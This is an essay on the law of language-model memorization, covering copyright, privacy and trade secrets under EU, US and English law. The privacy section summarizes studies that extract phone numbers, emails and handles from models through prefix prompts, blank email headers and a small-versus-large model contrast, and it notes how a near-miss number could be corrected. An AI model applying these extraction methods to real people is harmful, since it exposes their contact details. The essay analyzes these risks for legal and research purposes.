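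Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers who put articles online for free have implicitly licensed chatbots to reuse them (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). This is consistent with *Renckhoff*. On November 19, he made the point more generally in *Streamz*, a case about Belgian law. *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) summarizes his view that an online service performs an "autonomous act" that the publisher can control when it reuses an article already on the publisher's website.

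But the dolphin summary probably did not infringe Like Company's right, according to Szpunar. That is unsurprising, since so much of it was invented.

The opinion discusses the trained model only in its hypothetical part, under a heading which states that using protected works for training involves reproducing them. Szpunar includes this part for completeness but advises the judges not to answer the questions about training, because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and because training is not an online use of a press publication. The opinion also concludes that the exception for text and data mining generally permits training. Szpunar warns that some of the views on hypothetical matters are provisional, so they are weak authority for or against the Munich judgments. The proposed ruling does not bind the judges, who had only begun to deliberate when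 Szpunar delivered it.

They may well leave memorization aside. At the hearing in March 2026, a judge asked Google's lawyers whether they acknowledged the risk. Hong reported for Courthouse News that one of them conceded that statistical systems can't completely rule it out, but said there was no evidence that the model had reproduced specific articles.

If the court adopts the proposed ruling, it would still affect arguments about memorized text, because "systematically recognizable" is a stricter standard than possible access. A chatbot that returns a recognizable article once in 1,000 answers would hardly meet it. The ruling would also give weight to a provider's filters, whereas under the Munich judgments a provider with perfect filters would still have an unlawful copy on its servers.

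### The American prediction

Plaintiffs in more than 100 United States lawsuits claim that generative AI infringes copyright, but no American court has decided whether a model contains a copy of a work it memorized. Courts have rejected the broader claim that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data.

The Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed, and from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, directly or with a machine. Weights on a hard drive are in a material object, and needing a machine is no obstacle. The difficulty is that the same weights may or may not produce the work, depending on the prompt and on chance. Lemley and Cooper find the statute and the case law largely unhelpful on this. They predict that courts will take a functional approach, under which a model counts as containing a copy of a work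 only when extraction of that work is straightforward. (Lemley has represented defendants in some of the lawsuits they discuss, including *Kadrey v. Meta*, but had no clients as of July 2026.)

They call this result unsatisfying as policy, and it would have strange consequences. One file of weights would be a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. It could also become a copy of another book years after its release, with no change to the weights, if somebody published a better extraction method. The test also depends heavily on what "straightforward" means. The table shows how three standards might apply to text that is easier or harder to extract. Its answers are inferences, since none of the standards sets a numerical threshold.

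| Standard | A simple prompt nearly always works | A simple prompt works once in 1,000 attempts | Only a long prefix from the work succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mere possibility of access (*GEMA v Suno*) | Available | Unclear, since GEMA ran no prompt more than 176 times | Unclear, since the court relied on simple prompts |
| Systematically recognizable answers (Szpunar) | Available, if it replaces the original | Probably not available | Probably not available |
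| Straightforward extraction (Lemley and Cooper) | The model contains a copy | Unclear | Probably no copy |

Even if a model contains a copy, an American copyright owner would have to show that offering the model infringes an exclusive right. The nearest equivalent to the European right is the right to distribute copies to the public, and courts disagree about whether an offer is enough. In *Hotaling v. Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints* (1997), the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit held that a library distributes an unauthorized copy when it adds the copy to its collection, lists it in the catalog and lets the public use it, even if no one can prove a loan. Other courts have required evidence that somebody received a copy, notably in lawsuits against people who shared music files online. This dispute may not matter much for a popular open-weight model, because the owner could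 use download records to prove that people had received the weights.

### Memorization without infringement, and the reverse

All of these tests connect copyright to memorization, but there is a good case for keeping the two separate. Memorization is a technical property that any text can have, while copyright covers only original expression and only for a limited time. Memorizing a software license, a list of facts or a poem by Poe may infringe nobody's rights. A developer may also have permission, or a defense such as fair use.

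Infringement is also possible without memorization. The picture of Darth Vader on a bicycle did not copy any particular image, but copyright still protects the character. A close paraphrase of a news article can reuse the article's expression without matching any long run of words. A legal rule that covered only near-exact copies would miss both. A developer that eliminated memorization might wrongly conclude that its model could no longer infringe.

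Memorization still matters to an infringement claim, although these points show that the two are not the same. An owner usually has to prove that somebody copied the work, and a long, near-exact output that passes a matched comparison is excellent evidence of that. The court can then decide separately whether the copied material is protected and whether an exception applies. Cooper and Grimmelmann likewise treat memorization as a factual finding that comes before the legal analysis. The factual and legal questions were also separate in the *Suno* case, where Suno disputed both whether its models contained the compositions and whether the compositions were protected. Without the technical finding, a court would have to choose between metaphors, such as comparing the model to a JPEG file or to a student who has learned from many songs.

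### Why the threshold does not transfer

Courts in other areas of law could reuse some of the factual analysis in these cases. Whether a simple prompt reliably returns a text matters as much for a leaked secret as for a song lyric. The point in *Renckhoff* that a copy elsewhere remains after the original page is gone also applies to the deleted phone number, though the legal consequences there depend on data protection law.

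The "new public" idea is harder to apply to public accessibility because it depends on what the copyright owner agreed to. Anyone could already view the picture of Córdoba on the travel website when the school posted it, and a patent examiner would have treated anything it disclosed as public from the day it first appeared there.

Copyright also doesn't cover much of the information at issue in other disputes. A phone number is a fact, so copyright doesn't protect it. The scattered procedure is a method, so a model could explain every step in its own words without infringing the papers' copyright.

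The largest difference between these copyright cases and trade secret cases is who loses when a court finds that the material is available. In the copyright cases, the developer loses. The owner of the passage from the novel keeps the copyright however many people can read it, and gains a claim against one more unauthorized source. A trade secret's owner may lose protection altogether if a court finds that the secret has become available to the public.

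Suppose a model returns the leaked process document once in 200 attempts. A court that borrowed the "mere possibility of access" standard from *Suno* could hold that the model had made the document public. In *Suno*, this low threshold helped GEMA's songwriters and was defensible because it burdened the party that had trained the model and was selling access to it. Here it would help competitors and burden the company whose document leaked, which had neither trained the model nor sold access to it.

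## Personal information: when public once does not mean public now

In patent law, a document that has become public stays public, but privacy law often protects information that anyone can find or once could. The harm privacy law addresses depends on who gets the information, how easily, and on what terms, so a new way of finding an old fact can cause harm even if the fact was never secret.

### Practical obscurity

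The leading American case is *US Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). Journalists had used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the FBI for the criminal records of four members of the Medico family. A state crime commission had linked the family's company to organized crime. The FBI released the records of the three who had died and withheld those of the fourth, Charles Medico. The journalists argued that arrests and convictions are mostly public record, so he had little privacy left to protect.

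The Supreme Court sided with the FBI. It contrasted a computerized summary in one place with records that someone might find after "a diligent search of courthouse files, county archives, and local police stations". The effort of such a search gave Medico what the court called "practical obscurity", which the summary would have ended. The need for a diligent search therefore protected the person in *Reporters Committee*, whereas patent law counts a document as public if such a search would find it.

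The decision only interpreted an exemption in a statute about government files and did not create a right against private companies. Three months later, in *Florida Star v. B.J.F.*, the same court held that a newspaper was not liable for printing a rape victim's name, which it had lawfully copied from a report in a sheriff's press room.

European law goes further. In *Google Spain* (2014), Mario Costeja González complained that a Google search for his name led to two newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his property to recover social security debts. Spain's data protection authority let the newspaper keep the notices online, because a ministry had ordered their publication, but told Google to stop linking to them in searches for his name. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that the law could require this, reasoning that a search for a name assembles a profile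 that would otherwise be very hard to put together. A person can therefore have a link removed once the information is no longer relevant, unless the public has a stronger interest in it, for example because the person has a role in public life.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity accounts for both results. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), Nissenbaum describes privacy as "a right to appropriate flow of personal information", rather than a right to secrecy or control. Each social context, such as medicine or friendship, has its own norms for how information should flow. A norm specifies five things: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, or the terms on which the information passes (in confidence, for example). A practice that departs from the norm violates contextual integrity,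 at least on its face, but it may still be justified if it serves the purposes and values of the context better than the old practice did.

Under contextual integrity, a phone number on a personal page flows from the owner to the page's visitors rather than being simply public, and the owner can end that flow by taking the page down. A chatbot that later gives the number to strangers changes the sender, the recipients and the terms of the flow. However, contextual integrity is not a legal test, and it doesn't specify how likely an output must be before it matters.

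### When a model contains personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has no general exemption for public information. It covers any information relating to a person whom the holder of the data, or anyone else, could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. A developer that collects a phone number from an open web page is therefore processing personal data. It is less clear whether the number remains personal data after a model has been trained on it.

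The main guidance is the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The EDPB is the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities. It rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, and set out how an authority should decide:

1. If the developer designed the model to supply personal data from its training data, the model is not anonymous. An example is a model that imitates a particular person's voice.
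2. For any other model, the authority considers how likely it is that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model.
3. It also considers how likely it is that queries would produce such data, whether or not the user wanted it.
4. The model is anonymous only if both likelihoods are "insignificant for any data subject", meaning for every person whose data the developer used.

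The relevant means depend on the training data, how the developer releases the model, the extra information a person would need, the cost and time of getting it, and the available technology. An authority may therefore expect more testing of a model that anyone can use than of one that only a company's employees can use.

The developer must support its claim with evidence. The EDPB adds that passing tests against well-known attacks shows resistance only to those attacks. If the authority cannot confirm from the documentation that the developer took effective measures, it can find that the developer failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. In a patent case, by contrast, the challenger must prove that a document was accessible.

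Evidence that people can extract a document from a model supports treating the document as public in patent law, but in data protection law it means that the model still holds personal data, so the person the data describes keeps their rights over it.

Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a different view in a discussion paper of July 2024. It argued that a language model stores no personal data, because training breaks text into tokens and keeps only statistical relationships between them. Storing a model would therefore not be processing personal data, and people could not demand that a developer erase their data from the weights, though they could still exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The authority also considered extraction attacks too laborious, in general, to count as means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

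The argument about tokens is weak. A single letter doesn't identify anyone either, but a letter-by-letter encoding of an address book is still personal data. The EDPB similarly notes that information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it. Hamburg's argument about effort is better, because many extraction experiments start with text that an outsider would not have. But the effort required depends on the model and the information, so the argument supports the EDPB's case-by-case approach rather than a general rule.

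The EDPB's opinion guides the national authorities but does not bind courts. The Court of Justice addressed the definition of personal data in *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), which did not involve AI. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, objected that the agency had not told people their comments would go to Deloitte.

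The court held that coded data may be personal data for the agency, which could match codes to names, but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of doing so. The agency still had to tell people about the likely recipients when it collected their comments, because it could identify those people at that point.

The ruling could help a company that runs someone else's model and cannot realistically find out whose data the model memorized. It helps less when a model outputs a name and a phone number together, because anyone who reads the output can identify the person. With models, the difficult question is usually whether the information will come out at all, and the court had no reason to consider that.

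In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of this approach to the GDPR. Information would not be personal for an organization that could not itself identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. The change might help a small company that adapts an open-weight model and passes it on, but it would help the original developer less, because the developer may still have the training data. The EDPB and the EDPS urged lawmakers in February 2026 to reject the new definition, and a compromise text circulated in the Council that month reportedly dropped it. The existing definition applies until the European Parliament and the Council agree on a change.

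### California's exemption for public information

California answered the question about weights by statute. AB 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) to state that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including compressed files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

The word "capable" needs some limit, because a model that samples from its full vocabulary has some chance of producing any ten-digit number, including the numbers of people who were not in its training data. A sensible reading would require the number to pass a matched comparison.

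The amendment also left in place the CCPA's broad exemption for "publicly available" information, which the Act does not treat as personal information. Information qualifies if it is lawfully available from government records, or if a business has a reasonable basis to believe that it is "lawfully made available to the general public by the consumer" or by widely distributed media. It also qualifies if it comes from someone to whom the consumer disclosed it without restricting the audience. A number on an open personal page would normally fall under the exemption when a crawler collects it.

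The statute has no rule for information that its owner later withdraws. The argument for ending the exemption rests on the statute's present tense, since a business that knows the page is gone can hardly believe that the owner "is" making the number available. A developer would answer that the owner did once make the number available, and that the statute's words describe how information became public, not whether it remains public. Developers also can't easily monitor billions of pages, and free speech law disfavors penalizing people for repeating what they lawfully learned.

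The first reading seems better where the owner has notified the developer, because the exemption depends on what the business can reasonably believe. Without notice, the developer's belief may remain reasonable for a long time. Government records are different because they do not depend on the owner's choice.

Winning this argument might not get the number deleted. The CCPA's right to deletion covers personal information that a business collected "from the consumer", and a developer could reply that it collected the number from a website or Common Crawl. The number's owner would have to argue that copying a personal page counts as collecting from the person who wrote it.

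### How often personal information comes out

Recent experiments give very different extraction rates, largely because of what the researchers put in the prompt.

In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models on web pages from the Pile, a public training dataset. The pages contained personally identifiable information (PII) in the form of phone numbers, email addresses or Twitter handles. The researchers gave each model the 200 tokens before each item and counted exact matches under greedy decoding. They then repeated the test with machine translations of the same text. Searches for 200 translations of each type found none online, so the models had probably not seen the translations. The table shows how many of 3,000 phone numbers each of four models completed.

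| Model | Original English text | Spanish translation | German translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 495 (16.5%) | 21 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 388 (12.9%) | 111 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 285 (9.5%) | 61 | 10 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 138 (4.6%) | 3 | 1 |

With the original English text, three of the four rates are above the 3% to 5% that Subramani and colleagues found for phone numbers, but their test used a different model, shorter prompts and only 142 numbers. In the tests by Nazare and colleagues, GPT-J completed 16.5% of the phone numbers, 15.5% of the email addresses and 11.3% of the handles. They state that models leak handles far more often than phone numbers, which is true of the totals, but they tested three times as many handles as phone numbers.

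When the researchers paraphrased the English text before an email address or a handle, the number of successes fell to roughly a quarter or a third of the original number. Someone who remembers what a page was about, but not its words, would therefore do much worse than the headline figures.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that many apparent leaks are not memorization. They tested three multilingual models in 32 languages, prompting them with 100 tokens of preceding text. The largest model completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. For phone numbers completed correctly, the longest run of digits shared with the prompt averaged 85% of the number, compared with 18% for failures. In the successful cases, the preceding text often included a fax number or an extension that differed by a digit or two.

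Adapting a fax number in the prompt probably doesn't explain most of GPT-J's results, though the possibility is a good reason to check what a prompt reveals. Translating the prompt into French leaves the fax number's digits unchanged, so a model that was only adapting them should still have succeeded. With the French prompts, GPT-J wrote a phone number about half the time, but only 18 were correct, compared with 495 in English. This evidence is indirect because GPT-J was trained mainly on English and may handle French prompts less reliably.

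Luo and colleagues found that prompting with a person's name produced their phone number less than 0.01% of the time, and the few hits they inspected all came from prompts with an email address that contained the number's digits. This matters for practical obscurity because a name is what a stranger is most likely to have. By this measure, an obscure number is much harder to find through a model than through a search engine.

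Models also produce real contact details without being asked for a particular person's. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes giving GPT-J 5,000 blank email headers, with nothing after "From", "To" or "Subject". On average, the replies contained 374 different addresses from the Enron emails in its training data, which US regulators had published while investigating the company. Luo and colleagues asked their largest model for lists of phone numbers and got 2,074 real ones, though these were only 0.28% of the numbers it produced. They call this leakage negligible, which is fair from the point of view of someone looking for a particular number, but less so for the people whose numbers the model produced.

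### Partly memorized numbers

An exact-match test counts a phone number with one wrong digit as a failure. In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri measured how close such failures come to an exact match. For 7,000 sequences from the Pile, they checked whether the model's first choice for each of the last ten tokens was correct, given the text before it. Pythia 6.9B got all ten right in 10.5% of sequences and missed one or two in another 18.7%.

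They then tried to correct the misses with a much smaller model from the same family. At each step, their method favors tokens that the large model rates as much more probable than the small one does, since the difference may come from memorization. This recovered 9.1% of the sequences with one miss and 0.2% of those with two. The test text was not personal information, and they did not compare the results with unseen text, so some of the near misses may have been predictable rather than memorized.

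A person may not need such a method for a phone number. If a ten-digit US number has one wrong digit in an unknown position, there are 90 possible corrections. If the area code is known to be right, there are 63, which a determined person could dial in an afternoon. Subramani and colleagues also found that models reproduced area codes about five times as often as whole numbers. An area code can suggest where a person lives, although a model may guess the code from a town named on the page.

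### Why one success can be enough

A low average rate of disclosure does little to help the person whose details a model reveals. Someone who wants to harass that person needs their phone number only once, and can check it by calling. The victim can change the number, but the harasser will still know their address if the model revealed that too.

Averages can also hide large differences between people. If a model has memorized one phone number in 1,000, that number may come out nearly every time and the other 999 never, rather than everyone facing a 0.1% risk. The EDPB's phrase "for any data subject" addresses this by requiring the authority to consider the person at greatest risk.

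Taken literally, the phrase sets a standard that few large models could meet. Suppose the training data covers a million people, and each has an independent one in 100,000 chance that somebody could extract their details by reasonable means. The chance that this is possible for at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000 ≈ 99.995%

Subramani and colleagues estimate that the Pile alone contains about 300,000 US and Canadian phone numbers and 12.6 million email addresses, counting repeats. A developer could hardly show that the risk was insignificant for every person affected. Under the EDPB's test, most general-purpose models trained on the open web may therefore count as containing personal data, even though the test is formally applied case by case.

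### Facts that nobody wrote down

Extraction tests need a known target, so they can't count a fact that a model infers but no document contains. In *Beyond Memorization*, a 2024 paper that the EDPB cites, Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models comments by Reddit users and asked for personal attributes the users had not stated, such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time.

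Luo and colleagues found that their models, when given a name, sometimes produced the right email address for a person who was not in the training data, because many people use their first and last names in their Gmail addresses. A matched comparison would correctly show that this was not memorization, but the person would still receive any unwanted emails sent to that address.

The EDPB recognizes that a model may output inaccurate personal data because the outputs are statistical inferences. But the EDPB's test for anonymity covers only people whose data the developer used in training. A model that correctly guessed personal data about somebody else could still count as anonymous, although the GDPR could apply to the output and to whoever uses it. Removing every memorized phone number would therefore solve only part of the privacy problem, because the model could still guess personal data.

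### The case for leniency

*LLMs Are Not Databases* (Stout, 2026), a brief for the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that privacy law should focus on what models output and how people use it. In Stout's view, memorization is rare and mostly affects text that appears many times in the training data. The people most at risk therefore tend to be those with a large online presence, while a private person's details that appeared only once are unlikely to appear in a model's output. Developers can reduce the risk further by removing duplicates and filtering outputs. Stout warns that treating every model as a store of personal records would hold back useful technology to prevent marginal harms.

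The strongest part of this case is that personal data is hard to erase from a model. Deleting a phone number from a database takes seconds, but a model's weights have no single entry for it that could be deleted. The most reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the page that contained the number. Meta reported using about 7 million hours of processor time to train Llama 3.1 70B, so at an illustrative $2 an hour, retraining it for one request would cost $14 million. Methods for removing information from a finished model are cheaper, but Stout describes them as immature and notes that they can reduce the model's quality. *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) proposes one such method, which uses what the model has memorized to find and edit personal data. The edits may not carry over between languages. Nazare and colleagues cite research in which a fact deleted in English usually survived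 in Spanish or Chinese.

The evidence that memorization is rare is weaker than Stout suggests. Stout cites the GPT-2 study by Carlini and colleagues, in which researchers confirmed 604 memorized examples among more than 600,000 outputs, and gives a rate of about 0.1%. Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, had already explained that this figure is not a memorization rate. The researchers checked only about 1,800 outputs by hand, found that about 600 were memorized, and stopped because they had shown that the leak was possible. That one-third share is not the general rate either, because they had picked the outputs most likely to be memorized. Carlini adds that privacy researchers look for the worst case and report a minimum amount of memorization.

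Stout also lists phone numbers among the predictable strings that models reproduce most easily. Their format is predictable, but most of their digits are not. If models did reproduce phone numbers that easily, there would be more reason for concern about personal data.

There is some evidence of harm outside the laboratory. Novak cites an *MIT Technology Review* report about a software developer in Israel who received customer service calls after Gemini gave out the developer's number. The same report covered continuing research by the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab on how people can use chatbots to find personal information (*AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers*, 2026). We can't tell from such incidents how often chatbots give out people's numbers, or whether the numbers were memorized from training data, found through a web search or made up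 and happened to be real.

The cost of erasure is a good reason to limit the remedy, but it doesn't show that the data are not personal. An authority can accept that a model contains personal data and still not order retraining. It could require the developer to block the number in outputs now and leave the page out of the next model's training data. A filter that looks for the digits works whatever language the prompt is in. However, people can run an open-weight model on their own computers without the filter, which is a reason to expect more care before release.

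### The deleted phone number

Suppose a hosted model produces the number in nine out of ten attempts when prompted with the 200 tokens that preceded it on the deleted page, but almost never when prompted with only the owner's name.

Few outsiders could use the first prompt, since anyone with an archived copy of the page already has the number. The exception is someone whose copy has the number removed, like the attacker Chen and Shokri describe, who has a masked document. Under patent law, the prompt would probably not make the number accessible, because a diligent searcher would have no way of finding the prompt.

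Under the EDPB's test, the model is probably not anonymous, because the test considers the means available to the developer, which may still have the page in its training data. The owner could then ask the developer to erase the number, or object to its use if the developer relies on its own legitimate interests as the legal basis. Under Hamburg's approach, the owner could make demands only about what the chatbot outputs. For this hosted model, both approaches might well lead to the same filter in practice.

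Under California law, the number can exist in the model as personal information because the model can output it. The developer would rely on the exemption for public information, but its claim to that exemption would weaken once the owner told it that the page was gone. Even then, the owner would have a right to deletion only if they could show that the developer had collected the number "from the consumer".

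The phone number has kept most of its practical obscurity, since a stranger who knows only the owner's name cannot get it. It would lose that obscurity if a new version of the model gave it in answer to a plain question about the owner, or if the service found an old copy of the page by searching the web. By then the number might belong to somebody else. The number ChatGPT gave Novak was several years out of date, and phone companies reassign old numbers, so the person who receives the calls may never have published anything.

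## Trade secrets and confidences that a model has memorized

Although a person can keep privacy rights over a phone number that strangers can find, a company loses its trade secret once competitors can easily find it, even if the information got out through wrongdoing. A company whose document has ended up in a model therefore has to argue that people can't readily extract it, whereas GEMA had to prove that people could extract its songs.

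### What counts as secret

US federal law protects information as a trade secret only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and its secrecy gives it economic value. Under *18 U.S.C. § 1839* (2021), the information must not be "generally known to" or "readily ascertainable through proper means by" another person who could profit from it. Most state laws use nearly the same words.

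"Generally known" refers to what people in the field already know. A dyeing method familiar to every dye maker is not a secret, even if nobody else has heard of it. *18 U.S.C. § 1839* (2011) referred to "the public" instead, but Congress changed the wording in 2016.

"Readily ascertainable" covers information that competitors don't yet have but could easily get, for example from a trade journal or reference book. Sprankling reports in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* that most courts look at the time, effort and expense needed to get the information. One court held that a list of likely fireworks buyers was not readily ascertainable, because compiling it had taken hundreds of hours of cold calls. The test resembles reasonable diligence in patent law, but the burden of proof is reversed, because a company suing over a trade secret must prove that the information was secret.

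Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), information is secret only if it is not generally known among, or readily accessible to, people in "the circles that normally deal with" that kind of information. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) notes that this wording comes from TRIPS, the main international treaty on intellectual property. The directive applies the test to the information "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components", so a combination can be secret even if each part is public.

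Competitors may discover a secret by proper means, including independent development and reverse engineering, which is working out from a finished product how it was made. According to *Reverse Engineering* (2017), a chapter in an American Bar Association handbook, US law accepts reverse engineering even when the product contains trade secrets. The European Union directive similarly allows people to observe, study, take apart or test a product that is on the market. Improper means include theft, bribery and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy.

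### Secrets posted online

Some of the first cases about secrets on the internet concerned the Church of Scientology. The Religious Technology Center, which controls the church's advanced training materials, claimed them as trade secrets. In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom On-Line Com* (1995), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered documents that a former minister, Dennis Erlich, had posted to a newsgroup. Erlich said someone else had already posted eight of them anonymously.

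The judge found that more than 25 million people could have opened the earlier posts. Anyone who wanted to compete with the church would probably look in that newsgroup, so the documents had become generally known to its potential competitors, even though a temporary post was not like publication in a major newspaper. Erlich could rely on the anonymous posts although the posters had probably obtained the documents improperly, but he could not have relied on improper posts of his own.

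Two months later, in *Religious Technology Center v. Lerma* (1995), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled for *The Washington Post*, which had quoted 46 words from some of the church's documents. The documents had been in an open court file in California for 28 months. Church members had been signing the file out and holding it all day to keep others from reading it, but a clerk copied it for the newspaper on request. Another former member, Arnaldo Lerma, had also put the documents online more than ten days before the court ordered him to stop distributing them. The court held that the documents were no longer secret and gave more weight to the online posting than to the court file. It added that someone who merely downloads a secret from the internet is not liable for misappropriation.

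The judge in *Netcom* had been more cautious about the same court file and had declined to assume that its contents were generally known just because the public could have read them.

In *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004), the California Court of Appeal paid more attention to how far a secret had spread. The case concerned the scrambling system that stopped people from copying DVDs. DeCSS, a program that could defeat the system, appeared online in October 1999. The industry believed that the program's author had reverse engineered a licensed product in breach of the license. By the time the industry's licensing body sued in late December, at least 118 web pages had displayed or linked to the program.

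The court said that posting a secret online does not necessarily destroy it if the posting is "sufficiently obscure or transient or otherwise limited" that potential competitors do not generally learn the secret. The posting of DeCSS did not meet that description, because programmers around the world had been waiting for such a program and quickly reposted it. The court lifted a preliminary injunction against Andrew Bunner, one of those who had reposted it, because the licensing body had not shown that the information was still secret when he posted it or that stopping him would prevent further harm. The court did not finally decide whether the information was still a trade secret.

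The test in *Bunner* suits obscure sources better than a test based on how many people could have looked. If potential access were enough to end protection, a document on a page that nobody visits would lose it as quickly as DeCSS did. The trial judge had worried that ending protection for secrets posted online would encourage thieves to post them as widely as possible. The appeal court replied that the original thief may still have to pay damages, but acknowledged that a thief may be anonymous or have no money.

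### Confidences in English law

English law also protects confidential information through a duty of confidence, which can bind people who never agreed to keep a secret. The leading case, the House of Lords' *A.-G. v. Guardian Newspapers (No. 2)* (1990), concerned *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of the former MI5 officer Peter Wright. By the time the judges ruled, the book had come out around the world and anyone in Britain who wanted a copy could get one. They refused to stop newspapers from reporting its contents. (Since these were government secrets, the Crown also had to show that publication would harm the public interest.)

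Lord Goff said that the duty of confidence generally ends once information is "so generally accessible" that a court can no longer treat it as confidential. *The Sunday Times* still had to hand over its profits from an extract it printed two days before the book came out in the United States, because later publicity did not excuse the earlier breach.

In *PJS v News Group Newspapers Ltd* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that privacy claims are different. A newspaper wanted to report the extramarital encounters of an entertainer whom the court called PJS. An American magazine had already named PJS in print, articles had followed in Canada and Scotland, and details had spread across websites and social media. In a Mail Online survey, 20% of people said they already knew who PJS was. The court nevertheless kept an injunction in force in England and Wales until trial.

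Lord Mance accepted that the number of people who already know something can decide a confidentiality claim, but it can't decide a privacy claim in the same way, because each repetition may cause new intrusion and distress. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, PJS might have had difficulty getting a permanent injunction on the basis of confidentiality.

The owner of the leaked process document could not rely on this distinction, because a manufacturing process is not part of anyone's private life. But if the same leak included an employee's medical file, the employee might still get an injunction after the company had lost its secret.

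### Memorized but not necessarily available

IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* reported in April 2026 that no published decision had directly addressed whether information becomes readily ascertainable when people can get it by querying a generative model. The article predicts that courts will probably treat such information like information from traditional public sources.

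Memorization alone should not end a document's secrecy. Nobody learns the document merely because it is in a model's weights, so it is not generally known. If extracting it takes great effort, it is not readily ascertainable either. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) notes that source code can stay secret after a company distributes the compiled program, partly because the code is hard to recover from it. A memorized document that nobody could extract with a realistic number of queries is in much the same position.

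Human memory is a weaker comparison. Information that an employee has memorized can still be a trade secret, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*. But unlike the people who use a language model, the employee usually owes the company a duty of secrecy.

A document can lose its secrecy before any competitor retrieves it, because "readily ascertainable" refers to what competitors could do. A formula printed in a trade journal is not a secret even if no competitor has read that issue. But if one competitor retrieves the document and keeps it to itself, the document may still be secret, because the rest of the industry lacks it. The retrieval matters mainly as evidence of how easily others could retrieve it too.

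Some lawyers skip this step in their warnings. Mondaq's *Verbatim Recall in LLMs* suggests that if a model has ingested a client's confidential documents, it may store them in a form that anyone else can retrieve. The article relies on research in which fine-tuning brought out memorized text. But in the fine-tuning study by Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, the prompts were summaries the researchers had made from the books, and a competitor who has never seen a confidential document can't summarize it.

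The owner may need evidence about the model to prove that the information is still secret, but collecting that evidence can put the secret at risk. The usual extraction test starts by prompting the model with part of the document. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe with AI* (2026) warns that submitting a trade secret in a prompt may create evidence that its owner failed to protect it. A company can test an open-weight model on its own computers, but for a hosted model it would need terms that keep its prompts confidential and out of training. Vinti and Choy's *AI Everywhere, Secrets at Risk* (2026) describes similar risks when employees upload files to outside AI services.

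The requirement of reasonable measures may also cause trouble. The law professor Camilla Hrdy writes in *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (Written Description, 2025) that information people can easily extract with simple prompts is arguably not protected by reasonable precautions. This makes sense for an AI company that builds its own secrets into a product. But a company whose document was leaked did not put it in the model, so it would be fairer to ask how well that company guarded the document beforehand and how quickly it responded. The judge in *Netcom* cited a case in which information stayed secret despite being disclosed at a court hearing, because the owner had acted to seal the record.

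### Whether extraction is a proper means

Querying an open-weight model for a memorized secret differs from typical reverse engineering, although both involve analyzing a publicly available product, which anyone may do. Reverse engineering usually involves a product that the secret's owner chose to sell, whereas a model that has memorized a leaked document contains a copy that the owner never released.

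US law also prohibits people from using a secret if they know, or have reason to know, that it came from someone who obtained it improperly. A competitor who asks a model an innocent question and receives a page marked "confidential", with another company's name on it, has reason to be suspicious. English law could produce a similar result. In the *Spycatcher* case, Lord Goff thought that a duty of confidence could bind a passer-by who picks up an obviously confidential document that has blown out of a window. Neither rule helps the owner once the information is generally known.

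Even lawful methods of obtaining a trade secret can be improper. Sprankling discusses *E.I. duPont deNemours & Co. v. Christopher*, in which aerial photographs of an unfinished chemical plant apparently revealed a secret process. A federal appeals court held that taking them was improper, partly because roofing the construction site would have been enormously expensive. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), competitors used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes in four days from a public website. The Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that this might be improper even though anyone could look up individual quotes by hand, and sent the question back to the trial court.

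Sprankling doubts that courts would decide *Christopher* the same way today, now that anyone can look at satellite images. He expects them to accept AI as a proper means of learning secrets, partly because a model will probably piece a secret together from many sources rather than copy a competitor's website. That reason doesn't apply to a memorized document, which the model reproduces from a single original.

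The best answer probably depends on what the competitor did. Asking a chatbot a plain question about a process is ordinary research, but running hundreds of thousands of automated queries to recover a rival's document is much closer to what the bot did in *Compulife*. Breaking the provider's terms of use would also count against the competitor, though they mainly protect the provider and are not a promise to keep the rival's secret.

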